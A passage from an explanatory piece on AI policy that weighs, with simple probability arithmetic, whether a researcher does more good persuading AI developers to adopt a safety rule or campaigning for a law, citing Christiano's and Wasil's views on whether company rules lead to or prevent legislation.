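The third row represents Christiano's hope that company rules lead to laws. If a developer adopts the rule, legislators become 10 percentage points more likely to require it of everyone. This adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.013, which nearly doubles the value of the company rule. The fourth row represents Wasil's fear that company rules prevent laws. In this case, the researcher's success with a developer eliminates another campaigner's small chance of passing the law, which subtracts about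 0.004 from the value of the company rule and makes it lower than the value of the law. American legislators have so far copied companies' practice of publishing frameworks but not their promises to pause, so Christiano's assumption is easier to believe for a rule about running and reporting tests than for a promise to pause.

The calculation assumes that a rule covering a quarter of developers is a quarter as good as one covering them all. If the danger comes mainly from the least careful developer, who is also the least likely to adopt a rule voluntarily, the company rule is worth much less than that. The calculation also assumes that both rules are equally strict. The New York legislature's experience suggests that a bill can lose its most demanding parts before it takes effect, although a developer's lawyers can also weaken a draft of a company rule.

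The chances of adoption also depend on the researcher. In the original comparison, the law would match the company rule if its chance of adoption rose from 3 percent to a little over 5 percent. A former congressional aide who knows the members of the right committee might already have a better chance than that. An engineer whose tests developers already use would probably have much better odds with them.
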